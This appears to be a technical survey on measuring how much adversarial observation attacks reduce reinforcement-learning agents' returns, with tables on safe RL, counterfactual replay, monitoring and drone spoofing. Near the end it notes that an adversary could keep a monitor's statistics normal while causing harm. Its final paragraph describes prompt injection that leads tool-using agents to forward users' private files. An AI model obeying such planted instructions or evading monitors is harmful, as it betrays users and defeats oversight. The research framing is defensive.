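Trained agents show the same pattern. In the main results of the ACoE paper by Belaire and colleagues, the agent with the smallest gap under the maximal action difference (MAD) attack also had the highest return under that attack in only three of the eight tasks (Pong, Hopper and Ant). This comparison excludes the version of Protected that adapts during testing.

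| Task | Agent with the smallest gap | Its clean → attacked return | A3B's clean → attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | RAD | 21.0 → 20.6 | 23.8 → 23.2 |
| Motorway merging | CARRL | 12.6 → 12.6 | 14.91 → 14.88 |
| Freeway (Atari) | CARRL | 18.5 → 19.1 | 33.2 → 31.0 |
| Walker2d | A2B | 4,760 → 4,636 | 5,341 → 5,025 |
| HalfCheetah | RAD | 4,426 → 4,240 | 5,538 → 4,986 |

In every row, A3B earned more under attack than the other agent earned when it was not attacked. On HalfCheetah, for example, A3B would be the better choice even if the adversary attacked it in every episode and never attacked RAD.

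In Freeway, CARRL, a defence that plans for the worst case, scored 0.6 higher under attack than without it, although its attacked score has a spread of 1.2, so the gain may be chance. Its attacked score of 19.1 is about the same as WocaR's 19.8 and well above the undefended agent's 4. But RADIAL, RAD, A2B and A3B all scored between 29 and 31 under the same attack, with gaps of 2 to 4.

An agent with a low return without an attack can lose little, so its gap stays small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *LIBERO-MOR*, where they tested seven robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They applied 22 fixed kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, noisy joint readings and delayed commands, with no adversary choosing among them. UniVLA's success rate fell by 39.3 percentage points, less than AVA-VLA's 45.3 or OpenVLA-OFT's 43.9. But UniVLA had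 started at 79.0%, while the others started at 92.5% or higher, so its 39.7% success rate under disturbance was still the lowest of the seven.

### Clean return and gap together

The gap becomes useful for choosing an agent once the clean return stands next to it. Suppose an adversary attacks a share p of all episodes. The expected return is then

$$(1-p)\,J(\pi) + p\,J(\pi_\nu) = J(\pi) - p\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)\right].$$

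If an attack occurs with probability p, the agent's expected return is a straight line in p that starts at the clean return and falls by the return gap as p goes from 0 to 1. The training objective has the same form, with λ in place of p, which explains why choosing λ by the gap alone can produce an agent with a lower return both with and without an attack.

The lines of two agents cross where

$$p^* = \frac{J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)}{\text{gap}_1 - \text{gap}_2}.$$

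On HalfCheetah, an ordinary PPO agent earns a return of 5,794 without an attack and 1,491 under MAD, a gap of 4,303. A3B earns 256 less without an attack, but its gap is 3,751 smaller. The two agents earn the same average return, about 5,500, if the adversary attacks 256 / 3,751, or about 6.8%, of episodes. PPO is the better choice only below that rate.

For A3B and RAD, the formula gives p* = 1,112 / 366, or about 3. A share cannot exceed 1, so the lines do not cross at any possible share and A3B is always ahead.

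The break-even point between PPO and A3B varies with the task and the attack:

| Task | Attack | PPO | A3B | PPO is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | MAD | 5,794 → 1,491 | 5,538 → 4,986 | 6.8% |
| HalfCheetah | PGD | 5,794 → −27 | 5,538 → 5,110 | 4.7% |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 5,794 → −388 | 5,538 → 4,478 | 5.0% |
| Hopper | MAD | 4,128 → 1,110 | 3,766 → 3,370 | 13.8% |
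| Ant | MAD | 5,620 → 1,288 | 5,580 → 4,071 | 1.4% |
| Walker2d | MAD | 5,002 → 680 | 5,341 → 5,025 | never |

These percentages are sensitive to the clean scores. The break-even point under MAD on HalfCheetah would be 5.6% if PPO's clean score were 50 points lower, and 8.1% if it were 50 points higher. On Ant, the clean scores differ by only 40 points, about as much as their spreads, so PPO may have no advantage there.

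### What the break-even point assumes

The calculation assumes that the user knows both p and the attacker. A user who doesn't know p can still compare the possible regrets. On HalfCheetah, choosing A3B over PPO lowers the return by at most 256 per episode, if no attack ever occurs, while choosing PPO over A3B lowers it by up to 3,495, if a MAD attack occurs in every episode.

The calculation also assumes that p is the same for both agents. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor but less so for an attacker who picks targets, since attacking PPO gains far more than attacking A3B. The value of p must be a share of episodes. Attacking half the steps in every episode does not lower the return by half the gap, because one false report at the wrong moment can end an episode. The linear relationship fails for an agent like Protected, whose return in one episode depends on how many earlier episodes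 the adversary attacked.

Knowing which attack was used matters even more, because an agent's slope differs from one attack to another. Wibowo and colleagues warn that an agent can withstand one change to its observations and fail under another. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested this on Atari agents with simple image changes, such as blur, rotation and brightness, that required no access to the network. Over a range of brightness levels, robustly trained agents lost nearly all of their score while ordinary agents lost almost nothing. The results are more mixed than Korkmaz's conclusion that robust training makes agents more fragile. When the images in BankHeist were slightly blurred, an ordinary agent and one trained with RADIAL each lost about 98% of their score, while an agent with Zhang and colleagues' defence lost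 less than 1%.

When an agent may face several attackers, its expected return is the clean return minus the sum of the gaps they cause, each weighted by that attacker's share of episodes. This sum leaves out any attacker that nobody has tested, which treats its gap as zero.

### Dividing the gap

A gap of 552 on HalfCheetah and a gap of 2 in Pong are on different scales, so comparing them or averaging over tasks requires normalisation. One option is to divide by the clean return, as *MEMBOT* (2025) does for robots whose observations sometimes drop out. In *LIBERO-MOR*, dividing by the clean success rate moves UniVLA to last place because it keeps only 50.2% of that rate. Its low success rate also suggests it belongs there. But dividing doesn't correct the order on HalfCheetah, where RAD loses 4.2% of its clean return and A3B loses 10.0%.

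Relative loss, the gap divided by the clean return, is undefined when the clean return is zero and has the wrong sign when it is negative. In FetchReach, a robot arm's score is minus its distance from a target, so a perfect agent scores 0 and its relative loss is undefined. In Pong, an agent that scores −2 without an attack and −20 with one has a gap of 18 and a relative loss of 18 / (−2) = −9, as if the attack had helped.

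The result also depends on where the reward scale starts. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 1,000 to every return without changing which behaviour is best. A3B's gap would still be 552, but its relative loss would fall from 10.0% to 8.4%.

Dividing by a range of scores avoids both problems. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, convert each average return R to a score

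$$S = 100\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

with the same two reference values for every agent on a task. A constant added to all the returns cancels out. On their HalfCheetah scale, which runs from −280 for a random policy to 12,135 for an expert, the MAD gaps of RAD, A3B and PPO would be 1.5, 4.4 and 34.7 points. *ARB4WM* also divides by fixed constants, though without subtracting a minimum.

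A point can still mean different things in different tasks. The top reference for FetchReach is 0, the highest possible score, but for Pusher, another robot-arm task, it is −23.97, the score of an ordinary PPO agent. Scores can also exceed 100. The PPO agent that earned 4,128 would score 127 on the Hopper scale.

Korkmaz's measure of impact looks similar but uses a different denominator. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, defines it as

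$$\text{impact} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)}{J(\pi) - R_{\min}},$$

where R_min is the score from taking the worst possible action in every state. The 2023 paper uses a fixed minimum score for each game instead. For example, an attack that lowered an agent's Pong score to −20.8 had an impact of 0.995, which is what the formula gives for a clean score of 21 and a minimum of −21. The 2021 paper calls the first term of the denominator the maximum score, but it is the agent's own clean score. Impact is therefore the share of what this particular agent had to lose, and its denominator varies from agent to agent.

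Three agents from the ACoE paper show how much the choice matters. Their scores are for Pong under MAD.

| Agent | Clean → attacked | Gap | Gap ÷ clean return | Korkmaz's impact | Gap ÷ full range of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 21 → 11 | 10 | 47.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| WocaR | 21 → 18.7 | 2.3 | 11.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| CARRL | 13 → 11 | 2 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

CARRL looks slightly more robust than WocaR by the raw gap and the shared range, but slightly less robust by Korkmaz's impact. The more serious problem is that CARRL looks more robust than RADIAL by all four measures, even though RADIAL scores the same under attack and 8 points more without one.

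Changing the denominator cannot fix this. It is better to put the clean and attacked returns on the shared scale separately and then compare agents by their lines as before.

### Attacks that raise the return

A drop in return doesn't reliably measure an attack's harm when the reward leaves out something important. This happens in safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* that an attack can raise the agent's return while pushing its safety cost over the limit.

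Their argument starts from the best policy that stays within the limit. Any policy with a higher return, for instance one that drives too fast, must break the limit, because otherwise the first policy would not be the best safe one. An adversary that raises the return of the best safe policy has therefore made it unsafe. The earlier rule that no adversary can improve on an optimal policy doesn't apply, because this policy is optimal only among the safe ones.

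Liu and colleagues built one attack that chooses false observations to maximise the agent's reward and another that chooses them to maximise its cost. They tested both attacks on simulated cars, drones and four-legged ants. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost if it breaks a speed limit or crosses a boundary. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle but must stay inside a smaller safe region. The agents used a version of PPO that learns to respect a cost limit. The table shows averages under the reward-maximising attack for five random seeds, with 50 episodes each.

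| Task | Return, clean → attacked | Return gap | Safety cost, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.86 → 625.12 | −64.26 | 0.16 → 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 346.10 → 359.01 | −12.91 | 0.00 → 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 703.11 → 714.37 | −11.26 | 1.30 → 120.68 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.71 → 232.42 | −45.71 | 4.47 → 80.59 |
| Car-Circle | 446.83 → 296.17 | 150.66 | 1.32 → 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.94 → 121.85 | 585.09 | 4.55 → 20.01 |

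The return gap is negative in four of the six tasks, while the cost rises in all of them. Someone who monitored only the car's return in the Run task would see an 11% improvement. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the attack lowered the return it was meant to raise. An optimal attack could not lower the return, since it could always report the true observation. The actual attack chooses each reported observation separately, using learned estimates of the clean policy's action values, which can lead it to choose ones that lower the return.

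The MAD attack showed the opposite mismatch. It reduced the agents' returns considerably but raised their costs only slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent doing badly at its task may avoid the dangerous areas. Ranking attacks by return gap would then place a fairly harmless attack above one that makes the car drive too fast.

A safe agent can also have a negative gap. Liu and colleagues trained a car against their cost-maximising attack. Under the reward-raising attack, its return in the Run task rose from 505.76 to 549.07, a gap of −43.31, but its cost was only 0.02. A car trained on random noise had a gap of −26.16 and a cost of 183.88. The return gap cannot distinguish the safe car from the unsafe one, so the comparison needs a second gap, the attacked cost minus the clean cost. Without an attack, the safer car's return was about 10% lower than the undefended car's, and in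 Drone-Circle the same training more than halved the clean return.

Later papers differ on whether to measure both reward and safety cost. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes attacks that increase safety cost as important but leaves them out of its comparisons because it considers only adversaries that reduce reward. *TCRL* (2026) trains the agent to earn a high reward while keeping the worst-case safety cost low, and estimates that cost without building an explicit attacker.

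Total cost can also mislead. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* points out that an attack may end an episode early, leaving less time for costs to build up. Suppose a robot normally breaks a rule in 5% of an episode's 1,000 steps, for a total cost of 50. If an attack makes it break the rule in half of its steps and then crash after 40, the total cost is only 20. The paper therefore also reports the violation rate per step and how often episodes end early.

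### Averages and rare disasters

Even when the reward includes everything that matters, the gap is a difference between average returns. Suppose one attack delays a delivery robot in every episode, lowering its return by 5 each time. Another has no effect in 99 of every 100 episodes but makes the robot fall down a flight of stairs in the other, lowering its return by 500. Both attacks have a return gap of 5, although most owners would fear the second more.

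A short test may also miss the disaster. If an attack caused a disaster once in every thousand episodes on average, the 250 episodes that Belaire and colleagues ran for each method and condition would have a 78% chance of containing none.

One response is to compare only the worst episodes. At the junction, the policy that trusts the reports has a return of 4 in its worst tenth of episodes with true reports and −20 with swapped ones, a gap of 24. The policy that always goes has a return of −20 in its worst tenth either way, so its gap is still 0. Like the gap between averages, this gap doesn't show that a policy does badly even without an attack, so the clean and attacked returns again have to appear side by side.

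*RobustRLlib* comes closer to what a user needs by counting the share of episodes that stay within a safety budget. Two agents trained to open a drawer with a robot arm both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under changed friction, mass, delays and other physical conditions. SPiDR-PPO stayed within its budget for strain on the arm's joints in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO exceeded it in every episode. This test included no observation attack, but the same count works with or without one. Liu and colleagues trained their agents to meet a weaker kind of limit, which applies to the average cost, so an agent can meet it while going far over in a few episodes.

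## Measuring the gap for a deployed agent

Measuring the return gap is straightforward in a simulator, where the tester writes the reward function, reads the true state, and runs the same policy with and without an adversary. The result applies to a deployed agent only if the tested adversary resembles the one the agent meets and the simulator matches the world. Each of these five conditions can fail outside the simulator.

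### Recording the reward and the true state

A deployed agent may not record a reward. The reward function is used for training, and a company that buys a trained agent may never see it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecoms operators that receive control policies from several vendors as sealed programs or remote services. These operators can only send in observations and get back actions, so they have to write their own measure of success. The gap in that measure may differ from the gap in the vendor's reward.

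A recorded reward can also be wrong if the system computes it from the same readings that the adversary alters. At the junction with swapped reports, the logged reward would average 4.6, the apparent return, while the agent really earned 1.6. The measured gap would be 4.8 instead of 7.8. If the adversary always reported Clear, the logged reward would be 10 every time, more than the clean return of 9.4, although the agent earned 7.

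The remedy is to record outcomes through a channel the adversary can't reach, such as collision reports, delivery receipts or a separate sensor. These records are often sparse. A missing receipt shows that a delivery failed, but not which false observation caused it.

Calculating the return gap requires only the two returns, not the true state. But without the true state, an operator often can't tell whether an adversary interfered in an episode, or whether the interference stayed within ε. A second sensor helps, though it has errors of its own. Even when the return clearly drops, the operator can't identify the cause from the drop alone, because worn brakes can lower the return as much as a false observation can. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying the cause from an agent's data to future research.

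### Only one branch happens

A deployed agent runs each episode only once, with or without the attack. An operator can compare attacked and unattacked episodes in its records, but the adversary chose which ones to attack. Suppose the adversary attacks only when the junction is Blocked, and then reports Clear. The attacked episodes earn −20 and the others, all at clear junctions, earn 10. The difference is 30, but without the attack the agent would have earned 4 at the blocked junctions, so each attack lowered the return by 24.

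Random assignment removes this bias. If testers stage the attack in a random half of their trials, the difference in average return between the two halves estimates the return gap, even if the halves contain different situations. These trials can cause real damage, so they need a closed track or a supervisor who can take over. The estimate is valid only if an attack in one trial does not affect the next, which is false for agents that adapt during testing.

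### Paired runs

In a simulator, testers can often use far fewer episodes by giving the clean and attacked runs the same random numbers. Both agents then start in the same state and meet the same gusts of wind. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces this technique, common random numbers, to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall.

Let σ_c and σ_a be the standard deviations of the clean and attacked returns, and ρ the correlation between the two returns in a pair. With n pairs, the variance of the estimated gap is

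$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_a}{n}.$$

Without pairing, the last term in the numerator is zero. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, proves the same formula for comparing any two options on shared random seeds.

If both standard deviations are 50 and the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 5,000/n without pairing and 1,000/n with it. To estimate the gap with a standard error of 2, a tester needs 1,250 clean and 1,250 attacked episodes without pairing, but 250 of each with it.

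The saving depends on the correlation. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) attributes the correlation to shared starting conditions, shared random shocks and overlapping learning trajectories, and finds no benefit when the correlation is absent. An attack tends to weaken the correlation as the two runs diverge. Once a false report has sent one car down a side road, a traffic jam on the main road delays only the other car. The same random number can also end up determining different events in the two runs. This happens to every later number if the attacked car passes an extra junction that uses up one random number. Giving each source of chance its own numbers at each time step prevents this mismatch, but it doesn't stop the cars from taking different roads.

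Pairing therefore helps most with weak attacks, which leave much of the episode unchanged and whose gap is hardest to distinguish from chance. It helps little when an attack ruins every episode. In Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole test, the adversaries with no cap left the agents with about 10 of their 500 points, so the attacked returns had little room to vary.

Physical trials allow only rough pairing. Testers can match the route, load and time of day, but not the behaviour of every other driver.

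### What one episode would have earned

After an incident, an operator usually wants to know what return that episode would have had without the attack. The average gap doesn't give this, and a paired simulator run gives it only if the simulator handles chance the same way the world does.

Suppose a false report sends a car down a side road, where it arrives on time with probability 0.5. With a true report, it would have taken the main road and arrived on time with probability 0.8. Arriving on time earns 1 and arriving late earns 0, so the return gap is 0.3. The expected loss in one attacked episode depends on how luck on the two roads is related:

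| Relation between the roads | Expected loss if the attacked car was late | Expected loss if it was on time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time on the side road means on time on the main road | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Independent | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Late on the side road means on time on the main road | 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

All three relations give the same probabilities for each road taken separately. No number of test runs can distinguish them, because no car drives down both roads at once. But the relation affects the variance per pair, which is 0.21 in the first case, 0.41 in the second and 0.61 in the third, so a simulator written in the third way would make pairing worse than independent runs.

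A structural causal model specifies such a relation. It writes the next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a chance term:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

To reconstruct an attacked episode, an investigator works out which values of u could have produced it, then replays it with those values and the actions the policy would have taken on true reports. If the world has no randomness, the starting state and the policy's own random choices are enough for an exact replay. Exact replay is possible for many simulated robots but seldom on a public road.

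Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proved that the average difference between two policies can be divided exactly among individual episodes. They had medical treatment in mind, but taking π and π_ν as the two policies gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\mid\tau}\left[R(\tau_\pi(u)) - R(\tau)\right].$$

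τ is an attacked episode, R(τ) is its return, and τ_π(u) is the episode the clean policy would have produced with the same chance events. Every causal model that reproduces the observed probabilities gives the same total, but the models can divide it differently among episodes, as in the table.

Oberst and Sontag choose between models by assuming counterfactual stability, which means that a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. With only two outcomes, this assumption selects the first row of the table.

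Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max model when there are more than two outcomes. Each possible next state gets a random bonus from a Gumbel distribution, and the state whose log-probability plus bonus is highest occurs. A replay keeps bonuses that fit what happened and changes only the probabilities. The model satisfies counterfactual stability and can reproduce any probabilities over a finite list of states, but Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot confirm the model.

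Their own test shows how a replay can mislead. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a good treatment policy, then hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. A new policy learned from the remaining data looked better than the original by three methods, including the Gumbel-max replay, but was worse. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the replays, would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the hidden glucose level was dangerously low. The replay was still useful for picking out cases for a doctor to check against the full records.

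In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the range of answers across all causal models that fit the known probabilities. In one small example, the probability of reaching one state in the replay could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gave 0.65, slightly above the ordinary probability of 0.6. Lally and colleagues consider this increase implausible because the state was possible in the real episode but did not occur. They also assume that such a state cannot become more likely in the replay. Together with counterfactual stability, this assumption gives exactly 0.6.

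The ranges are narrow when the environment is nearly predictable. In a grid task with little randomness, their average width was 0.08 under both assumptions, compared with 0.55 in a more random version. An investigator could use such ranges to bound the loss from one attack, but would need the true states and the transition probabilities, which are hard to obtain for a delivery robot on a busy street.

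### The tested adversary and the simulated world

CORE-RL is a procedure for deciding whether to accept a policy that a buyer can only query. GS and colleagues tested 12 policies, trained with four algorithms on three simulated tasks. An ant had to move while respecting a safety limit, and a point robot and a car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes at each of several levels of noise in the observations and actions. An episode counted as a failure if the agent didn't complete its task or its safety cost exceeded 100.

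A policy passes at a given noise level if the Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on its true failure rate calculated from the number of failures, is at most 5%. For a single noise level at 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough. Covering nine levels at once, as most of the tests do, would take 88 failure-free episodes at each level. The levels at which a policy passes show the conditions in which it can be used.

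Only two of the 12 policies passed without noise, and both were trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalises safety costs. None passed with 5% Gaussian noise in the observations. The table shows the failure rates of the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies with no noise in their actions.

| Task | No disturbance | Gaussian noise, 0.05 | "Adversarial" disturbance, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.8% | 92.0% | 3.1% |
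| Point robot | 2.9% | 38.9% | 2.9% |
| Car | 4.6% | 74.1% | 4.7% |

The ant's average return fell from 2,863 to −52 under the noise, a gap of 2,915. Its safety cost also fell, from 30 to 3, probably because it hardly moved. Someone who checked only the safety cost would have seen an improvement, but the combined failure rate also includes failures to finish the task.

GS and colleagues limit the size of the disturbance in the last column but describe no search for the most harmful one, so the column is not a test against an adversary in the sense used elsewhere in the field. The disturbance also did far less damage than random noise, though the two may be on different scales. GS and colleagues scale the noise to the range of each input and don't say that they do the same for the disturbance. In effect, CORE-RL deals only with noise. Its guarantee holds for the distribution of noise in the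 test, which an attacker need not follow.

Even in a perfect simulator, a tested attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case gap. Testers can make the bound more relevant by including learned and adaptive attackers and by basing the attacker's budget on what an outsider could physically change, which includes a road sign but not a car's internal memory. They also need to repeat the tests when someone discovers a new attack.

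The CORE-RL data also show how much a gap can depend on the simulated world. The next table covers a car trained with ordinary PPO. It gives the car's failure rates with true observations and with 5% uniform noise, in three arrangements of its surroundings.

| Layout | True observations | Noisy observations | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.5% | 64.8% | +45.3 |
| Mildly changed | 90.9% | 69.9% | −21.1 |
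| Strongly changed | 68.3% | 74.9% | +6.6 |

In the mildly changed layout, noise appears to help, though a tester who knew only the original layout would have expected it to hurt. With true observations, the car always completed its task but exceeded the safety limit in 91% of episodes. With noise, it exceeded the limit in only 14% of episodes but failed to complete the task in 62%.

Varying the layout, friction and mass in the simulator reduces the risk of such a surprise. Another check is to compare clean returns in the simulator with clean returns in real trials. If they differ, there is little reason to trust the simulated gap. A match is only weak reassurance, because an attack can push the agent into states it never visits in clean trials, and the simulator may be inaccurate in those states.

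The pass marks are less precise than they look. The TRPO-Lagrangian car failed without noise, with a measured failure rate of 4.6%, but passed with 5% or 10% noise in its actions, with a rate of 4.4% in both cases. The upper limits on these rates fell just above or below 5%. For the point robot, the method gives a lower limit of −278 on an average return of 22. This limit is useless because the formula allows for any return within a fixed range, which the published figures imply is 20,000 wide.

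### Monitoring an agent in use

Monitoring can continue after deployment, when no second branch exists. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose a measure that needs neither a reward nor access to the network. It compares what the agent observes (S), what it does (A) and what it observes next (S′):

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

The entropy H measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The mutual information I measures how much the observation and action reveal about the next observation. P is 0 if they reveal nothing, and it can't exceed 0.5. If a sensor or motor starts to behave differently, P should move away from its usual value.

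Hafez and colleagues trained 21 agents on HalfCheetah and tested each under eight disturbances, making 168 trials. The disturbances were two levels of observation noise, three of action noise, two of external force, and one increase in gravity. Each trial had 14 normal episodes followed by 36 disturbed ones. The monitor raised an alarm when P or any of three related measures moved more than three standard deviations from its normal average.

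The monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while the same rule applied to the reward detected 44.0%. The median detection delay was 42 windows of data for the monitor and 184 for the reward. A new window starts every 50 steps, so these delays are about 2,100 and 9,200 steps, or about two and nine episodes. An attack that ruins a single episode would usually be over before the alarm.

The comparison favours the monitor because it has four measures that can raise an alarm and the reward has only one. P alone detected 73.2%. Hafez and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not analyse false alarms on separate undisturbed data. Each trial has about 700 windows after the disturbance begins. If a measure followed a normal distribution, about two of those windows would cross the threshold even without a disturbance. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, since the reward raised no alarm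 in more than half of the trials, but the 89.3% is hard to interpret without knowing that rate.

An alarm also doesn't measure lost return. Some of the disturbances that didn't change the reward may have had a return gap close to zero, in which case the unchanged reward was accurate. The study also didn't include an adversary. An adversary controls both the S and the S′ that the monitor receives, so it could try to keep their statistics normal while causing harm.

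### Aircraft with false positions

Zongo and Wei (2026) include an adversary in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They simulate about 65 small drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. Each drone's policy chooses whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, based on positions from satellite navigation. They count near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 metres of each other. This count does not depend on a reward function.

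Buildings and jammers can distort satellite positions. Zongo and Wei write the reported state as

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi,$$

where s is the true state and ξ is a false one chosen by the adversary. The false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 metres along each axis and 2 metres per second in speed. R sets how far the report moves towards it. The adversary follows a fixed rule that makes aircraft appear further apart and less likely to converge than they really are.

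One defence, observation filtering, gives the policy the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reports. The operator must choose the largest R to guard against, because the true value is unknown in flight. The table shows near-collisions per episode, averaged over 100 episodes, with the filter set for R = 0.7.

| R | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
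| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The strongest attack adds 0.65 near-collisions per episode without the filter and none with it. Weaker attacks reduce the number when the filter is used. The filter allows for two aircraft being up to 84 metres closer along each axis than reported. This probably cancels much of the adversary's exaggeration but distorts true reports. The filter therefore seems to make flights without an attack more dangerous, although 0.02 and 0.08 correspond to only two and eight near-collisions in 100 episodes.

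The filter's effect depends heavily on the R it is set for. A filter set for R = 0.1 gave little protection once the real R reached 0.25, and when the reports were true, one set for R = 1 caused more near-collisions than no filter. Zongo and Wei also tried overriding the policy's actions whenever they broke a safety rule, which made almost no difference.

These results come from a simulator and one hand-built adversary, which does not adjust its rule to the filter and cannot falsify an aircraft's heading. Zongo and Wei warn that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on approach look like a crossing.

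### Language-model agents that use tools

Benchmarks for language-model agents make the same comparison using success rate instead of return. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads while working for a user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often an agent completes users' tasks with and without such an attack. It separately measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's instructions. This second measure is needed because an agent might book the user's flight correctly and also forward the user's private files, which would leave no gap in the success rate.
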